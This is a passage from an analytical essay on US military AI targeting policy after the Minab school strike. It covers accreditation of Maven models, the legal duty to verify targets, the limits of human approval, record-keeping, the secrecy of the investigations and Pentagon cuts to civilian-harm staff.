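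The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the adoption of useful technology. That is plausible, and delay can also reduce accuracy, since a unit that waits a year for approval may spend it using a worse model. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, describes the memorandum as paying lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum's timing is also open to criticism, because the repeal took effect at once while officials had 90 days to write a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems.

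The older documents appear to remain in force. The Pentagon's principles and those of the intelligence agencies predate Biden's memorandum, so its repeal doesn't affect them, and Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's principles. It is less certain that the intelligence community's 2025 directive on AI, which requires labels on machine-made data, still applies, because the new memorandum doesn't list the guidance it withdraws. The new memorandum also requires every agency to bring its policies into line. The American changes don't affect JSP 936 or NATO's principles, and there is no sign that either will be withdrawn. The allies kept NATO's principles when they revised their AI strategy in 2024.

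The memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

Congress may add rules of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill for 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require supervision by a person, a way to intervene or stop the system, monitoring data for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These requirements improve on "appropriate"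 because an inspector can check whether a stop button or a record exists. The draft also urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons. It will become law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Approving a model before use

In June 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, announced a pilot scheme to accredit models that analyse satellite and aerial imagery. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, presented the scheme, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, as a standard way to evaluate models from different developers. The agency does not appear to have published the criteria, the pass marks or a list of models that have failed.

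Without those details, outsiders can't tell how far to trust an accreditation. A useful certificate would list the definition of each category, the model's version, the sensors and terrain used in the test, and both error rates. A unit in the Philippines would have learned little from the label "Accredited for vehicles" on a model trained to find them in Afghanistan. The scheme covers geospatial models, so a chatbot that summarises their detections would presumably need separate approval.

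Accreditation most easily becomes a formality when models are retrained often. Suppose a command uses 24 models, vendors retrain each one every month, and a proper test takes three days. Testing every version would take 864 days a year, the work of about four full-time testers. If there is only one tester, the command must either use old models or assume that each new version is as good as the last. Making that assumption is more tempting, because the command knows the old model's weaknesses but not the new one's.

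There may not be enough independent testers. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The June memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and it calls for a test range if Congress provides the money. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which Maven's early models lacked in snow and jungle. The methods need not be published, and they are useful only if someone has the authority to block the use of a model that fails.

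Another clause forbids arrangements that let a company disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the accreditation, since a vendor can't replace the tested model on its own. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault also needs the government's approval before switching the model off.

### Keeping a model to its purpose

A model approved for sorting video can end up supporting strikes without further approval, because everyone sees its output on the same platform. Under the Pentagon's principles, such systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. If a detector marks trucks for an analyst to examine, and the same marks then appear on a targeting officer's map, the detector has a second use, for which the tolerable rate of false alarms is much lower.

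Directive 3000.09 doesn't close this gap. It requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops or fields them, but it generally exempts weapons that engage only targets a person has selected. If Maven proposes a building as a target, an officer accepts it and a missile flies to the coordinates, a person has selected the target under the directive. The directive doesn't treat the software that proposed the building as a weapon. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June news report from NOTUS, makes the broader point that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or set specific protocols for testing it.

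CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The software that proposes targets would then face the same scrutiny as the missile. Such a definition would be hard to limit. Maven also handles logistics and situation reports, and a definition that covered every tool contributing to a strike could class a map or an analyst's search program as a weapon. Just Security favours tighter definitions within the present directive, because officials already use its terms interchangeably and loose terms can lead to mistakes in deployment.

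A rule based on use would avoid much of this dispute. It could require the approval when a result enters a list of proposed targets, whatever the software is called. An analyst could then search for trucks freely, and the stricter tests would apply once somebody used a detection to propose an attack. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised the same gap a week after the president signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", as well as by weapons. He also asked who was responsible for limiting civilian harm from such tools, and requested answers by 26 June.

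### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools a force uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but Just Security's analysis of Minab explains that these duties are widely recognised as customary law, which still binds the country.

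Someone who relies on a classification therefore has to verify it with other evidence, because repeating it to a lawyer or a commander doesn't show that it is correct. A military objective must also qualify "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a label that was correct in 2013 needs evidence from 2026 to support an attack that year. If there is doubt about whether a school or another place normally used by civilians serves a military purpose, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it doesn't.

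None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. A calibrated score of 98% for "trucks being loaded" doesn't satisfy them, because the legal question is whose trucks they are and what they carry. Suppose an officer receives such an alert for the invented unit's northern depot. If a drone is already overhead and the trucks aren't about to leave, a closer look is feasible, so he has to take it. If they will leave within minutes, he may have to decide with less information, but he still can't use the classifier's confidence that trucks are being loaded to make up for not knowing whose they are or what they carry.

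What is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available. A commander could argue that nobody can re-examine a thousand sites on the first day of a war, but the commander's side chose both the date and the number of sites, which weakens the argument. Just Security found it hard to reconcile the duty with the use of years-old data for a fixed site whose change was visible in unclassified satellite images. That seems right for a building that would still be there the next day. Haste is easier to justify for a mobile missile launcher, which could move before anyone re-examines it.

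US doctrine also protects a commander who reasonably and in good faith believes a target to be lawful. When a machine classifies the target, whether that belief was reasonable will often depend on what the display showed. An officer who sees only "naval facility" has a better defence than one who sees "naval facility, not checked since 2016". This gives commanders a perverse reason to prefer displays that show less, unless the rules also make it unreasonable to rely on a label with no date.

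### Reviewing each result

In American practice, people are already expected to review targets several times. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that intelligence officers are expected to update and verify old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The military experts Albergotti consulted said human reviewers would also look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers noticed an anomaly, they would normally ask for computer vision to be used to compare satellite images for changes.

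That order is wrong because the comparison starts only after a person has noticed something, and people tend to miss gradual changes. Running it on every fixed target would take few resources, and people would then judge only the sites that had changed. It isn't known whether anyone requested such a comparison for the school.

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies the label, but Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to confirm it, according to Just Security. Each of them can reasonably assume that somebody else has looked at the image. Maven's language model drafted a legal justification for each strike in the Iran campaign, Air Force Times reported. The lawyer's review can be especially weak, because a lawyer who edits that draft checks whether the reasoning fits the label, not whether the label is correct.

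### The dispute over human approval

Officials usually defend these systems by saying that a person makes the decision. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg in September that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and that commanders decide whether to strike. This defence has merit because a commander can refuse to strike, has a legal duty to refuse when a target is unlawful and, unlike a model, can be court-martialled for neglecting that duty. If software made the decision, the developer, the trainer and the user could each blame the others. A rule that one named officer must always give approval prevents that.

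Critics reply that a signature shows who approved a strike but not whether they had checked it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine's output, as the Arms Control Association reported in May. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

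On the first day of the war, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single officer who approved 1,000 targets without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Several officers shared the work, and planners had prepared many of the targets years before. A quick final approval could therefore have relied on a careful earlier review, but only if that review was up to date, and many of the Iranian entries were not.

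Minab also challenges the claim that approval keeps responsibility clear. People approved the strike, yet nine months later the public doesn't know who they were or what they saw. Just Security describes the failure as systemic rather than individual. It considers a war crime charge unlikely to succeed without evidence that someone knew the building was a school, and suggests the lesser military offence of dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. Even then, prosecutors would have to connect the failure to a particular person. Later reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old data strengthen the case that somebody neglected a duty, although the warnings didn't mention a school. In October EconoTimes reported that a UN mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, so lawyers disagree on the war crime question too.

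There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An officer with 86 seconds and no access to the source images would fit that description, and blaming that officer would not change the database, the deadline or the display.

Human approval settles who must answer for a strike, which is reason enough to keep it. But it prevents errors only if the approver has the evidence, has enough time to examine it, and can refuse without having to justify the delay. A command can check its review times and rejection rates for signs of trouble.

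A reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless, or may have received a list with no protected sites on it. If two in every thousand targets are really protected sites, a list of 1,000 has about a 14% chance of containing none. The command can tell these cases apart by planting a few entries that it knows to be wrong, as with the old clips in an analyst's queue.

### Records that someone else can use

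Every later check depends on records that show more than the final decision. To examine a machine classification, an investigator needs the original data and its date, the model's version, the score and threshold, the explanation shown on screen, anything that contradicted the result, and what the reviewer opened before accepting the result. The record should also include any language model's prompt and answer.

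The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are probably the most valuable of these because they can reveal a fault before anyone dies. An analyst who removes a clinic from a target list, for example, has found a fault that may affect other entries, but at present that discovery may stay in the analyst's own files.

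A record doesn't help if the people who need it can't see it. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note about Minab did what a traceability rule would require, but it made no difference because the note stayed in a separate system. Rules on records should therefore specify who must receive a correction and how soon they must respond. Secrecy makes this harder. It is often necessary to hide a source's identity from most users, but not the fact that a building has become a school.

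### Inquiries after Minab

Both customary law and the Pentagon's own instructions require an investigation when there is a credible report of a serious violation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators wrote to the Pentagon in March, within weeks of the strike. They asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

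The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, a sensible protection against a command judging itself. But the findings went to Central Command, which kept them. Cohen reported that it had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, while other commanders who might have learned from them were still ordering strikes on Iran. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong. Trump told Fox News he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

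The third-stage damage assessment, which nobody had ordered by early July, might have provided a second opinion. Cohen's sources linked its absence to the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier. That assessment, of the same kind, contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source also disputed the official explanation that the independent investigation had replaced the third-stage assessment, saying that both could have been done at the same time. Whatever the motive, the leaders whose decisions were in question could choose not to request the assessment.

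The Associated Press reported that by July the administration had neither released any findings nor directly accepted blame. Central Command's Adm. Brad Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The full inquiry was still secret in late October. If those under investigation can keep an inquiry secret, it may still improve their procedures, but outsiders can't check whether the changes address the causes.

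### Changes to target review

Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have altered the platform in dozens of ways, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report from September. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian or military use. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and Central Command has strengthened the steps for updating planned targets before it authorises a strike.

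These changes address the right failure, but Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If Maven flags a building as a school and nobody edits the official entry, the correction will again be missing from the database, and a planner who uses the database without Maven will see the old label.

Central Command hasn't published any measure of how well the new checks work. An obvious test would be to run the revised software on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only information available that day. The results should include whether it caught the school, how many other protected sites it found, and how many lawful targets it wrongly flagged. The developers knew about the school when they made the changes, so catching it would prove little by itself.

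Someone also has to review the flags. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. In the invented search of 5,000 old sites, the software raised 258 flags that each took half an hour to review, which would take one person more than three weeks but could be done by ten people in two days.

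The cuts were part of a wider retreat. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme that called for detailed analysis of the risk to civilians before an attack, including up-to-date maps of where they were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and fired inspectors general, who investigate departments from within. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. Some of them may have an interest in defending it, but mapping civilians near a target could have identified a school beside a naval base.

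*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or report publicly after grave civilian harm. Commanders would resist a complete halt during a war, since an opponent could use the pause and might fake an incident to cause one. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. After a strike on a misidentified building, it would require the command to stop attacking other fixed sites with equally old entries until someone had looked at a current image of each. The command could continue to strike launchers and aircraft meanwhile.
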